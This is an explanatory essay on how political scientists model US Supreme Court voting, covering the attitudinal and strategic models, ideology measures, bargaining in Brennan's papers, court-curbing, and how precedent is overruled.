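Appeals courts could overturn a sentence that ignored the federal guidelines, but no court sits above the Supreme Court. Its nine justices should therefore be the American judges most free to vote as they like, and political scientists have been counting their votes since the 1940s to see whether they do. The most influential theory from this work is the attitudinal model, which holds that justices vote according to their policy preferences, given the facts of the case.

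### From voting blocs to the attitudinal model

C. Herman Pritchett, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, counted how often each pair of Supreme Court justices agreed in split decisions from 1937 to 1947. In *The Roosevelt Court* (1948), he showed that they formed fairly stable blocs, which he could arrange from left to right. Because the justices in a case all work from the same record and law, Pritchett reasoned that their disagreements must come from the justices themselves.

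That difference may be about the role of courts rather than policy, as Pritchett acknowledged in a later book. Felix Frankfurter helped found the American Civil Liberties Union before he joined the Court in 1939, yet in 1943 he voted to let West Virginia expel children who refused to salute the flag. He wrote that he personally shared the majority's libertarian views, but, much as Holmes had in *Lochner*, he thought judges should usually leave such questions to legislatures. *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson, 2025) counts only 42% of his votes in split cases as liberal.

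Glendon Schubert, in *The Judicial Mind* (1965), borrowed a method from psychology that places justices and cases on the same scale. In cases about police searches, for example, a more intrusive search lies further along the scale. Each justice's position, now called an ideal point, marks the most intrusion he will accept. He upholds searches that are less intrusive than that and rejects those that are more intrusive. On this account, even two justices with very different attitudes will both reject a search that is intrusive enough.

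Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth gave the theory that justices vote according to their ideology its standard form in *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* (1993). They took from the realists the premise that text, precedent and the intentions of lawmakers can support either side in the cases the Court hears. They added that justices care about policy and have almost no reason not to vote for the policies they prefer. Justices have life tenure, and no higher court can reverse them. Few want another job, so most don't need to please anyone who could offer them one. They also choose which cases to hear, so they can turn away weak appeals that any judge would reject.

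These conditions support the theory but also limit where it applies. A trial judge has life tenure too, but she must hear the cases assigned to her, an appeals court may reverse her, and she may hope for promotion. The attitudinal model therefore does not predict that she will follow her preferences as freely as a justice does.

Facts are also important in the theory. In an earlier study of search cases, Segal found that the justices were more likely to uphold a search if the police had a warrant and less likely if the police had searched a home. He and Spaeth treated these as facts that each justice reacts to from his own ideological position. But a warrant matters to judges largely because the Fourth Amendment mentions warrants, so the "facts" in the model already reflect a good deal of law.

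### Two ways to measure ideology

To test the theory, researchers need to know a justice's ideology. In *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (1989), Segal and Albert Cover measured it using editorials from four newspapers, some liberal and some more conservative, published between a justice's nomination and confirmation. Readers classified each relevant paragraph by whether it described the nominee as liberal, moderate or conservative. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the number of liberal paragraphs minus the number of conservative ones, divided by the total. A nominee with 12 liberal, 4 moderate and 4 conservative paragraphs scores (12 − 4) / 20 = 0.4.

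Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn (2002) instead estimated ideal points from the votes themselves. Their formula for the probability that a justice votes for a given side is

Φ(α + βθ)

where θ is the justice's ideal point, with higher numbers meaning more conservative, and α and β describe the case. Φ turns any number into a probability, namely the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that number. The formula comes from assuming that a justice leans toward the side closer to her own position but that other, random influences can tip her vote.

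In a case with α = 0 and β = 1, a justice at θ = −2 votes for the conservative side with probability Φ(−2), or about 2%, and a justice at θ = 1 does so with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If the conservative side has a much weaker claim, so that α is instead −2, the justice at θ = 1 votes for it with probability Φ(−1), or about 16%. If β is 0, ideology makes no difference and every justice has the same probability of voting for the conservative side.

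A computer searches for the ideal points and case values that best fit all the votes in split decisions. It leaves out unanimous decisions because they don't show which justices are to the left of others. It also allows each justice's ideal point to shift a little from term to term. Epstein and colleagues report the resulting scores for the 2024–25 term, along with each justice's share of liberal votes. The third column shows the formula's result for the case with α = 0 and β = 1.

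| Justice | Ideal point | Chance of a conservative vote in the example | Liberal votes in split cases | Liberal votes in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | −4.19 | under 1% | 84% | 71% |
| Jackson | −2.80 | under 1% | 88% | 73% |
| Kagan | −1.85 | 3% | 72% | 64% |
| Roberts | 0.33 | 63% | 44% | 48% |
| Barrett | 0.53 | 70% | 41% | 46% |
| Kavanaugh | 0.56 | 71% | 38% | 45% |
| Gorsuch | 1.10 | 87% | 39% | 46% |
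| Alito | 2.53 | 99% | 16% | 33% |
| Thomas | 3.11 | over 99% | 19% | 34% |

Democratic presidents appointed the three justices at the top of the table, and Republican presidents appointed the other six. The gap between Jackson and Alito is 72 percentage points in split cases and 40 points in all cases, including unanimous ones.

### What the votes show

Segal and Cover found a correlation of 0.80 between their ideology scores and the share of liberal votes that justices cast in civil liberties cases. This is a close relationship, but it concerns each justice's average over many cases and does not mean that ideology predicts 80% of votes. Suppose a court has a liberal who votes for the liberal side 60% of the time and a conservative who does so 40% of the time. The justices' ideology scores would correlate perfectly with their averages, yet someone who guessed each vote from ideology alone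 would be right only 60% of the time.

Some individual scores also predict votes poorly. Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun received the same conservative score from the editorials, but by Epstein and colleagues' count, Burger voted for the liberal side in 23% of split cases over his career and Blackmun in 52%. Segal and other researchers later extended the scores to earlier justices and found that the scores predicted the votes of Franklin Roosevelt's and Harry Truman's appointees less well.

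The president's party was once an even poorer guide to how justices voted. In the 1953 through 1957 terms, Democratic appointees were at most one percentage point more liberal than Republican ones, and in some terms they were less liberal. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, appointed Earl Warren and William Brennan, who each took the liberal side in at least three-quarters of their votes in split cases. The gap has averaged 22 points since 1953 and reached 49 points in 2024–25. Presidents may have become better at choosing nominees who share their preferences, so the wider gap does not show that justices have become more willing to vote their own.

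Truscott and Feldman (2025) report in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, compiled for SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, that the justices were unanimous in 42% of cases. Ten cases were decided 6–3. In six of those, about 9% of all cases, the three Democratic appointees dissented together. In the other four, the dissenters were Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch, the three justices with the most conservative ideal points. There are 84 ways to pick three dissenters from nine justices, and only two of them group the three most liberal or the three most conservative justices. All ten decisions fit one of those two.

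The next term had many more ideological splits. In *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?*, Schramm (2026) cites SCOTUSblog figures showing that 28.8% of cases in 2025–26 were decided 6–3, and 22.7% of cases were 6–3 along ideological lines. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* counts 13 such ideological splits among the 57 argued cases with written opinions, which is nearly the same share. But 25 cases were unanimous. Fritze's *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* puts that share at just under 44%, close to the twenty-year average. Even Thomas and Jackson, the pair who agreed least, favored the same outcome in 52% of the argued cases.

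The figures are weak evidence for Schramm's conclusion that the Court's polarization is hardening, because the same nine justices sat in both terms and nothing suggests that their views changed much in a year. In 2025–26, however, the Court heard many more disputes over President Trump's policies, as well as major cases on voting rights and campaign finance. The share of ideological splits depends on which cases the Court hears as well as on how far apart the justices' views are. That share averaged 13.74% from 2020–21 through 2024–25, according to SCOTUSblog, so the first of the two terms was unusually low and the second unusually high.

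These statistics also leave out much of the Court's work. In 2025–26 the full Court ruled on 133 emergency applications, which ask it to act while a case is still going on. The justices do not have to disclose their votes on these applications (SCOTUSblog, *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack*, 2026). The law professor Steve Vladeck finds in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026) that the divisions on them were consistently ideological. But nobody can calculate how often the justices split, because some who disagreed may have kept silent.

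### Circular scores and doubtful labels

As critics point out, ideal points can't explain justices' votes, because they are calculated from those votes. Saying that Thomas votes conservatively because he has a score of 3.11 is no more informative than saying that he does so because he usually does. Segal-Cover scores avoid this problem because they are based on newspaper editorials published before the justices had cast any votes on the Court.

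Researchers can also avoid this circularity by using one term to predict another. In Epstein and colleagues' figures, the nine justices' shares of liberal votes in 2023–24 correlate at about 0.96 with their shares in 2024–25, so something stable about the justices carries over from one set of cases to the next. The correlation isn't enough to determine whether that is a preference about policy or a view about how to read the law. The editorials don't settle this either, because they may discuss a nominee's legal philosophy as well as his politics.

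To count liberal votes, researchers must decide which side of each case is the liberal one. Most use the Supreme Court Database, which Spaeth started. It generally treats a vote as liberal if it favors a criminal defendant, a person claiming a civil right, a union against an employer, or the government against a business it regulates. The rule works well for an ordinary robbery case, but some cases are harder to classify. In 2026, the Court unanimously limited the government's power to take guns from regular drug users. That ruling helps people accused of crimes, usually a liberal result, and expands gun rights, usually a conservative one.

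In *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, Anna Harvey and Michael Woodruff (2013) found a subtler problem. The database's coders decide what issue a case is about, and that choice affects which outcome counts as liberal. Harvey and Woodruff compared the database with issue codes assigned without regard to how the Court had ruled. The differences suggested that the original coders' expectations had influenced their choices, making conservative courts' results look more conservative than they were.

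Martin and Quinn's method largely avoids this problem. They record only whether a justice voted to reverse or affirm the lower court, and infer from the pattern of votes which side appealed to which justices. Someone still has to decide which end of the resulting scale to call conservative, but with Thomas at one end and Sotomayor at the other, few people would dispute the label. The scores have no policy content, however. If every case on the docket became more favorable to conservatives and the justices split in the same way as before, their scores would stay the same.

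The left–right order does not fit every case either. In 2026 Roberts, Barrett and Gorsuch joined the three liberals in striking down Trump's emergency tariffs, while Kavanaugh wrote the lead dissent. Gorsuch has a more conservative ideal point than Kavanaugh, so judging by the scale, Kavanaugh was the more likely of the two to join the liberals.

### The cases that reach the Court

The justices split along ideological lines in 23% of the cases they decide, but those cases are among the least likely to have an answer that every competent lawyer accepts. Few disputes that the law plainly settles are appealed, and according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, the Court agrees to hear fewer than 1% of the petitions it receives. The Court often chooses questions on which lower courts have disagreed.

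Segal and Spaeth can accept all of this, because the Supreme Court's control of its docket is one of their premises. They were explaining how the Court votes, not how law works in general. But evidence about a few dozen cases a year cannot show that judges ignore the law in the millions of cases that never reach the justices. It also doesn't show that a justice would vote according to her preferences in an easy case, since she seldom gets one.

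Unanimous cases are harder to interpret. They look like good evidence that law constrains the justices, since people as far apart as Thomas and Jackson agree on the result. But the attitudinal model can also explain them, because some facts are extreme enough to put every justice on the same side. In the formula, a case with α = 6 and β = 1 gives even Sotomayor about a 96% chance of voting for the conservative side. Many unanimous cases, though, concern matters such as filing deadlines and which court can hear a suit. It is hard to believe that all nine justices had strong policy preferences about these that happened to agree. A shared reading of the statute seems more likely, though a justice with no preference either way gives up no policy goal by following the law.

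### Politics or legal philosophy?

Chief Justice Roberts complained in May 2026 that people see the justices as "truly political actors". City Journal likewise rejects that view, arguing that all nine justices are trying to interpret the law faithfully and that most of them read the Constitution by its original public meaning and statutes by their plain text. It says the justices often split 6–3 because they disagree about how to interpret law. It points out that the Court ruled against Trump on tariffs, birthright citizenship and sending the National Guard into cities, and that three or four Republican appointees dissented in 11 cases.

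Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The attitudinal model predicts votes from ideology, not loyalty to a president, and a conservative may dislike tariffs. The model also predicts that the more moderate conservatives will sometimes join the liberals, leaving the other conservatives in dissent. In 2025–26 the most frequent 5–4 lineup put Roberts and Kavanaugh with the three liberals, which is close to what their estimated ideological positions would suggest. Still, Adam Feldman, a scholar who keeps statistics on the Court, told The Washington Times (2026) that the close cases that divided conservatives had not usually been the most controversial, but that several this term were.

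The deeper difficulty, which Peckham's votes raised, is that legal philosophy and politics usually favor the same outcome. Presidents know this, and choose nominees partly for their legal philosophy because they expect to like the results. A justice may also have adopted her philosophy because she liked its results, perhaps without realizing it.

Antonin Scalia's judicial philosophy conflicted with his politics in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment protects burning the American flag. Scalia, one of the most conservative justices, voted with the majority and later said that he would have jailed flag burners if it had been up to him. John Paul Stevens, who was usually liberal, dissented. Scalia's vote is a clear counterexample to the claim that justices always vote their policy preferences. But Segal and Spaeth needed only the weaker claim that they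 usually do, and one case cannot show how often legal doctrine outweighs those preferences.

### Does doctrine change votes?

In *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999), Spaeth and Segal tried to measure whether precedent influences justices' votes independently of their own views. They studied justices who had dissented from an important ruling and later faced the same issue again, because justices who agreed with the ruling would have voted for it anyway. The dissenters switched to support the precedent only about 12% of the time. The test is clever, but the Court's choice of cases affects the result. The Court has little reason to hear a dispute that a precedent clearly settles, so the cases in which dissenters would have followed precedent may never appear in the data.

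In *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making* (2002), Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer looked for a different kind of influence. They suggested that major rulings change which facts the justices treat as important. Their example was a pair of free speech cases from 1972. Chicago had banned picketing near schools but made an exception for labor disputes, and the Court struck down the ban because it depended on what the picketers' signs were about. On the same day, the Court upheld a Rockford, Illinois, ban on disruptive noise near schools, which applied regardless of the message. After these rulings, a law that singled out particular messages was supposed to face a much harder test than one that did not.

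Richards and Kritzer used the justices' votes in free speech cases before and after 1972 to estimate how much each fact mattered, while accounting for ideology. The distinction between the two kinds of law mattered more after 1972, and the change was statistically significant. They accepted that conservative and liberal justices still voted differently, but concluded that the new doctrine had changed what both groups responded to.

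In *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010), Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader objected that the test treated every vote as a separate piece of evidence. Nine justices voting on one case are responding to the same facts and arguments, so an unusual case can produce nine unusual votes. Counting them separately is a bit like flipping a coin once and writing the result down nine times. This overstates the evidence, so an ordinary fluctuation can look like a change in the law.

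Lax and Rader proposed shuffling the cases at random into a false "before" and a false "after" and repeating the comparison many times. If random shuffles often produce a difference as large as the real one, the real one is no evidence that the precedent had an effect. They applied this test to free speech and to other areas where researchers had reported similar changes, and found little evidence that the precedents had affected votes.

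Their criticism of the original test seems correct, but it leaves the question open. Counting cases rather than votes leaves much less data, so a real but moderate effect would be easy to miss. Xun Pang and colleagues (2012) used a statistical model to find the dates of any changes instead of choosing them beforehand. Their results were consistent with changes in cases on the separation of church and state and in administrative law, but gave little support to the changes that researchers had proposed for free speech and police searches. All these studies look for sudden shifts, so they would probably miss the effect of a doctrine that developed gradually or had constrained the justices all along.

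In *Does Legal Doctrine Matter?* (2008), Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman compared justices with politicians to separate the influence of law from that of policy preferences. Presidents and members of Congress often say publicly how they think the Court should rule, or whether a past ruling was right. Bailey and Maltzman assumed that these statements reflect policy preferences and not legal duties, and used them to estimate each case's position on a left–right scale. If a justice then voted differently from politicians with similar preferences, in the direction that a legal principle required, they attributed the difference to law. For example, after *Texas v. Johnson*, the Senate voted 97 to 3 to express its disappointment with the ruling, so policy preferences alone poorly explain the five votes in the majority.

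Bailey and Maltzman tested three principles, which were following precedent, deferring to Congress, and reading the First Amendment's protection of speech strictly. They found that all three influenced justices' votes, even after accounting for policy preferences. But their method depends on politicians stating their real preferences, and few senators facing reelection would have wanted to defend flag burning. Some of the influence they attribute to law may therefore come from the fact that justices never have to face voters. That explanation works less well for deference to Congress, where a justice upholds a statute she would have voted against.

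The influence of each principle also varied by justice. Some gave considerable weight to precedent and little to Congress, and others did the reverse. If Bailey and Maltzman are right, a president who replaces a justice may change how much the law constrains the Court, as well as which policies it prefers.

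## Do judges adjust their rulings to what others will accept?

*The Choices Justices Make* (1998), by the political scientists Lee Epstein and Jack Knight, sets out the strategic model, which holds that judges pursue their preferences but adjust to how colleagues, legislatures and executives will respond. A justice can't make policy with her vote alone, because she usually needs four colleagues to agree on an opinion, and Congress may respond by changing the law or weakening the Court. The attitudinal model, by contrast, assumes that justices simply vote for the policies they prefer.

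Epstein and Knight (1995), in *Documenting Strategic Interaction on the U.S. Supreme Court*, consider a case in which the Court must decide how long police may hold a suspect arrested without a warrant before someone checks that they had good grounds for the arrest. One justice prefers 48 hours, then 36, then 24. On the attitudinal model, she supports 48 hours whatever her colleagues think, while on the strategic model she may support 36 if that keeps them from choosing 24. A count of votes to affirm or reverse can miss this compromise, because the number of hours appears only in the opinion.

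### Bargaining over a beer law

Justice William Brennan's papers show such a compromise being made. How strictly courts apply the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection depends on whom a law treats differently. Under the lenient "rational basis" test, a law stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Under "strict scrutiny", which courts apply to racial distinctions, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling aim. In the early 1970s, the justices had not settled how strictly to review laws that treat men and women differently.

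In 1973 the Supreme Court was deciding *Frontiero v. Richardson*, about a military benefits scheme that gave less to the husbands of servicewomen than to the wives of servicemen. Brennan wanted to apply strict scrutiny, but he first drafted a narrow opinion against the scheme, as he understood the justices had agreed. In the note he sent with the draft, *Memorandum to the Conference*, Brennan (1973) offered to write a broader opinion applying strict scrutiny, since "perhaps there is a Court for such an approach". Powell (1973) was among those who objected, arguing that the Court would be preempting the Equal Rights Amendment, which the states were then considering. Eight justices voted against the scheme, but only three joined Brennan's broader opinion, leaving it one vote short of a majority.

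Three years later, Brennan had another chance in *Craig v. Boren*. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. At the justices' private conference, Brennan proposed a test "in between" the other two, although Epstein and Knight say his files leave no doubt that he still preferred strict scrutiny. Before Brennan circulated a draft, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that he might join, particularly if the opinion did not treat sex like race. Justice Harry Blackmun privately asked for changes. After reading the draft, Burger wrote that Brennan's test went further than he could accept, and he eventually dissented.

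Brennan kept his majority. He wrote that a law distinguishing between the sexes must serve important aims and be "substantially related" to achieving them. Oklahoma's law failed because the state's best evidence showed only that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drinking-related driving offenses. Justice William Rehnquist complained that the majority had taken its test "out of thin air". The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Supreme Court Decisions & Women's Rights* calls the test a compromise that left many people dissatisfied, but courts have used it ever since.

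Epstein and Knight looked for similar behavior in the papers of Brennan and Justice Thurgood Marshall. They examined 157 cases from the 1983 term and 125 important cases from the 1969 to 1985 terms.

| | Cases from the 1983 term | Important cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least one justice changed his or her vote after the conference | about 50% | nearly 70% |
| The outcome changed after the conference | 10% | 21% |
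| A justice tried to bargain with the author of the opinion | 43% | 65% |
| The reasoning or policy in the opinion changed significantly | 45% | 62% |

These figures probably understate the bargaining, because justices also talked in person and sent notes that neither Brennan nor Marshall received. But a change of vote or a request for revisions isn't always strategic. A well-argued draft may have persuaded the justice, or she may have thought a passage misstated the law. The evidence weakens the attitudinal account of opinions more than it weakens the account of who wins, since the outcome stayed the same in about four-fifths of even the important cases.

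### The Court and Congress on a line

Congress can override the Court's reading of a statute by passing a new statute. Political scientists model this as a separation-of-powers game. In a simple example that leaves out the president for now, the possible policies lie on a line from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives prefers 4, the Senate prefers 7, and each wants the policy as close as possible to its own point. The Court rules first, and both chambers must agree to any new statute.

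If the Court prefers 5, it can rule at 5, since neither chamber can change the policy alone. The House wants to move it down and the Senate wants to move it up, so each blocks the other.

If a court that prefers 2 rules at 2, both chambers will want a higher number, and they can agree on a statute somewhere between 4 and 6. The House would refuse anything above 6, since that would be further from its preferred 4 than the ruling was. The court does better to rule at 4, because the House then has what it wants and will block any change. At worst, the court gets the same policy that Congress would have enacted anyway. For the same reason, a court that prefers 9 rules at 7.

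An election can therefore change the Court's rulings without changing its members. If the House moves from 4 to 6, the Court that prefers 2 has to rule at 6. A president can give the Court more freedom. If he prefers 1 and Congress lacks the votes to override his veto, the Court can safely rule at 2.

The game is hard to test because the attitudinal model also predicts that a court at 5 will rule at 5. The two models' predictions differ only for courts outside the range that Congress will leave alone. Segal (1997) tested both models in *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts*, using justices' votes in cases about statutes from 1947 to 1992. Some tests showed signs of adjustment, but most did not, and direct comparisons clearly favored the attitudinal model. He concluded that justices mostly vote their own preferences because their position lets them. Passing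 a statute is difficult, so Congress will seldom override a ruling, and a justice may reasonably ignore the threat.

Congress cannot override a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute, but it can propose an amendment, cut the Court's budget, limit the cases it may hear or impeach justices. Segal, Westerland and Lindquist (2011), in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review*, found no sign that the Court considered the chance of an override in constitutional cases. But the Court was less willing to strike down laws when it was ideologically far from Congress. This suggests the justices were protecting the Court's powers rather than any particular ruling.

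### Cases the Court leaves alone

The most cautious thing justices can do is refuse a case, and a study of decided cases can miss that. The Supreme Court was reluctant to take up bans on interracial marriage in the years after *Brown v. Board of Education*, and did not strike them down until 1967. If justices turn away the cases most likely to provoke a fight, the cases they do decide may make them look less cautious than they are.

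In *Pulling Punches* (2006), Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman therefore tracked the laws Congress had enacted, whether or not the Court reviewed them. They found that the Court, which had a conservative majority, became considerably more likely to strike down liberal laws after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. In *Ducking Trouble* (2009), they examined the Court's choice of cases directly and found that the Court was less likely to review a law when the justices were ideologically far from Congress. These results make Segal's conclusion less secure, because he counted votes only in cases the justices had agreed to hear.

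Clark, in *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy*, suggests that Supreme Court justices respond even to threats that Congress is unlikely to carry out. He collected every bill introduced in Congress from 1877 to 2006 to restrict the power of the courts. Many never got a committee hearing. But members of Congress know their voters, so the justices may see such a bill as a sign that the public is losing patience with the Court. One justice told Clark that the Court takes care "not to reach too far" when the public is paying close attention.

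A bill attacking the Court is a stronger warning when it comes from a Congress that likes the Court's policies, because that Congress has no reason to attack unless voters are angry. A Congress that dislikes those policies may attack anyway. Suppose the justices think there is a 20% chance that voters are angry enough to reject a bold ruling. If a hostile Congress always introduces a bill when voters are angry, and half the time when they aren't, then seeing a bill raises the justices' estimate only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. In Clark's model, the Court loses as much from a rejected ruling as it gains from an accepted one, so it would still go ahead.

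In Clark's main estimate, a year with ten such bills was followed by about half as many rulings against federal laws as a year with none. The margin of error is wide, from a reduction of about a quarter to about 70%. The Court struck down 284 federal laws over the whole period, and Clark estimates that it would have struck down another 143 if nobody had introduced these bills. That estimate assumes that the bills caused the restraint. His evidence that attacks by allies matter more is weaker. The effect was statistically significant only when the Court's own party controlled Congress, but the difference between the effects under the two parties was well within the margin of error.

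Studies show that the Court becomes more liberal when the public does. This may be because justices fear losing public support, but the events that changed other people's opinions may also have changed theirs. The political scientists Epstein and Knight acknowledge this problem in *Strategic Accounts of Judging*.

### Judges who turned on a weakening government

American justices have rarely lost their jobs over a ruling. Argentina's constitution also promised justices tenure for life, but new governments regularly replaced them. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, reports that justices there had served an average of 5.6 years since the Perón era, compared with 16.3 in the United States. Helmke argued that such insecure judges have a reason to rule against the government in power when it is about to fall, because the next government will decide whether to keep them.

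She tested this on 7,562 votes that justices cast between 1976 and 1995 in cases where the government had an interest. Under the military dictatorship, justices voted against the government 36% of the time through 1980. As the regime was collapsing, the share rose to 48% in 1982 and was 46% in 1983. Under President Raúl Alfonsín, it rose from about 37% to an average of 47% in his last two years, when strikes and hyperinflation had crippled his government. Carlos Menem was popular and heading for reelection at the end of his first term, so his justices had nothing to gain by ruling against him. They voted against his government 40% of the time in 1993 but only about 25% in the next two years.

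The justices also defected in important cases. In disputes over the military government's decrees, the share of votes against the government rose from 24% in 1981 to 51% in 1983. The pattern under Alfonsín is less clear, since the share of votes against his decrees reached 58% in 1986, well before his government ended.

The justices may have disliked the government all along and felt free to rule against it once it could no longer punish them. This is plausible for the military period, but less so for Alfonsín, who had chosen his own justices. The contrast with Menem also makes it hard to attribute the defections to a general habit of ruling against governments late in their terms. Defection didn't work very well, though. Alfonsín replaced all of the military's justices, and Menem enlarged the Court from five members to nine and won a majority on it.

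Courts in richer democracies face pressure too. Versteeg (2026) explains in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* that institutions in several established democracies have recently tried to limit judicial independence because they disliked courts' rulings. Some courts have successfully resisted, while others have lost some of their independence.

### Three judges on a panel

Lower-court judges have more people to consider than justices do, including those who could reverse or promote them. Epstein and Knight cite a finding that federal judges with a realistic chance of promotion gave harsher sentences than those without one, perhaps to avoid looking soft on crime.

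The federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three and assign judges to them largely at random, so researchers can compare how appointees of the same party vote when they sit with different colleagues. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and two coauthors did this for thousands of rulings in politically contested fields. Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side roughly half the time, and Republican appointees about 40 percent of the time. The party of the other two judges mattered about as much as the judge's own. Appointees of either party voted more like the other party's appointees when they sat with two of them.

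The judges may simply be learning from one another. A judge who hears a good argument from a colleague with different views may notice something she had missed. If so, it shouldn't matter which party controls the higher courts, because the argument is equally good either way.

Judges may also want to avoid dissents. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner argue that a dissent makes more work for everyone on the panel and usually brings its author little benefit, so the judge in the minority has a reason to go along and the other two have a reason to compromise. This explanation fits an exception in Sunstein and colleagues' results. In abortion and death penalty cases, judges' votes differed by party but did not depend noticeably on their colleagues. Judges who care deeply about an issue are more likely to think a dissent is worth the trouble.

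Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller proposed in 1998 that the judge in the minority acts as a whistleblower. If the other two judges want to stretch the law to reach a result they like, she can threaten to write a dissent that alerts the full court of appeals or the Supreme Court. Her threat should work best when the higher court shares her views and the law is fairly clear. Epstein and Knight report that some later studies found evidence of this effect. They also cite research suggesting that dissenting benefits a judge more than Epstein, Landes and Posner assumed. All of these explanations could be partly right. Each predicts that mixed panels will be more moderate, so the totals by party cannot distinguish between them.

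### A ruling that nobody wanted

Realists hold that when the legal sources leave a case open, the judge's own views help settle it. If the strategic model is right, those views may not appear in the ruling. Suppose all nine justices prefer policies between 1 and 3 on the line, with the House still at 4 and the Senate at 7. They would unanimously rule at 4, and anyone who inferred their preferences from the ruling would be wrong about all nine.

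Votes can mislead in the same way, which is a problem for ideal points estimated from them. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, by Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, models a court that decides both who wins and what rule to announce. In the model, judges may vote for a side they don't favor, especially in extreme cases, so the court can look less polarized than it is.

The opinion also may not reflect anyone's actual reasoning. Henry Hart and Sacks wanted judges to justify their rulings with principles they would apply in like cases. But a sentence may be in an opinion only because the fifth justice demanded it. Later judges will still treat that sentence as a reason and apply it to people the justices didn't have in mind when they bargained over it, as courts have done with the test from *Craig*.

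The strategic model can also explain any decision if researchers decide afterward what the judge wanted, so Epstein and Knight warn that researchers must specify judges' goals in advance. Epstein and Knight now think they were partly wrong in 1998 to treat policy as the justices' overriding goal. Judges may also want a good reputation, a pleasant workplace, more leisure, more money or a better job. A judge who wants other lawyers to respect her has a selfish reason to follow a clear statute.

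The whistleblower theory goes further, implying that law can constrain even judges who care only about policy. They follow a rule they dislike because, if they broke it, a colleague would expose them and a higher court would reverse them. But this works only if the higher court wants the rule enforced, and no higher court can reverse the Supreme Court.

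## What happens to precedent when the judges change?

No higher court can reverse the Supreme Court, but later justices can overrule its decisions. If they do so mainly after the Court's membership changes, a ruling on a disputed point of law may last only as long as the majority that made it.

### Following a ruling one thinks wrong

A justice who agrees with an earlier ruling would vote the same way without it, so precedent affects her vote only when she thinks the ruling was wrong. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided", she is expected to follow it anyway unless she has a good reason not to. According to Howe's *Overturning precedent on the Roberts court*, the doctrine is meant to keep the law stable, predictable and fair, and to maintain public confidence in the courts.

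Chief Justice John Roberts followed the doctrine of precedent in 2020. In 2016, he had dissented when the Court struck down a Texas law that required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. When a nearly identical Louisiana law came before the Court in *June Medical Services v. Russo*, he said he still thought the Texas ruling was wrong, but he followed it, and his vote decided the case.

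The duty to follow precedent is strongest for rulings about statutes. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the inventor of a Spider-Man toy wanted royalties to continue after his patent expired. A 1964 ruling prohibited this, and many economists considered that ruling a mistake. The Court kept it, partly because Congress could change the rule by passing a statute. Justices feel freer to overrule constitutional rulings because Congress can't override those by statute.

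Even in constitutional cases, the justices say that it isn't enough to think the earlier ruling wrong. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a 2019 dissent, which Law & Crime quotes, that judges may not reverse a decision "just because they never liked it". Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) sets out the five questions that the majority asked when it overruled *Roe v. Wade*:

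- How serious was the error?
- How good was the reasoning?
- Can courts apply the rule consistently?
- Has the ruling distorted other areas of law?
- Have people relied on it?

A justice who thinks a ruling is wrong will usually also think it is harmful and badly reasoned, so asking about its harm and reasoning adds little to her first opinion. Workability and reliance are more likely to persuade her to keep it, because a mistaken rule can still be clear, and people may have built their lives or businesses around it.

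### Four reversals

| Earlier ruling | Ruling that overruled it | Changes of membership | Members of the earlier majority still serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hepburn v. Griswold* (1870), 4–3 | *Knox v. Lee* (1871), 5–4 | Strong for Grier; Bradley in a new seat | Four, who all dissented |
| *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), 5–4 | *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), 6–3 | Kennedy for Powell; Souter for Brennan | Three, who all dissented |
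| *Roe v. Wade* (1973), 7–2, and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), 5–4 | *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), 5–4 on overruling | Every seat since *Roe*; most recently before *Dobbs*, Kavanaugh for Kennedy and Barrett for Ginsburg | None |
| *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), 9–0 | *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), 6–3 | Every seat, several times | None |

The first reversal, known as the Legal Tender Cases, concerned paper money that Congress issued during the Civil War and required creditors to accept. Mrs. Hepburn had promised in 1860 to pay Henry Griswold $11,250. The debt fell due five days before Congress passed the paper-money statute, and paper dollars were soon worth less than gold ones. In February 1870 the Court held that Congress could not make creditors accept paper for debts that predated the statute. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote the opinion,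 although he had issued the paper money as Treasury secretary. The justices had voted 5–3, but Robert Grier retired a week before the announcement.

On the day the Court announced *Hepburn*, President Ulysses Grant nominated William Strong and Joseph Bradley. As a judge in Pennsylvania, Strong had already voted to uphold the statute. Fifteen months later he wrote the opinion overruling *Hepburn*, joined by Bradley and the three *Hepburn* dissenters. He argued that a government fighting for its survival could help pay for the war by making paper money legal tender. He added that people had made contracts since 1862 expecting to pay in paper, and that *Hepburn* had been decided by a divided court without its full number of justices. Chase protested that a new majority of five to four had reversed an old one of five to three.

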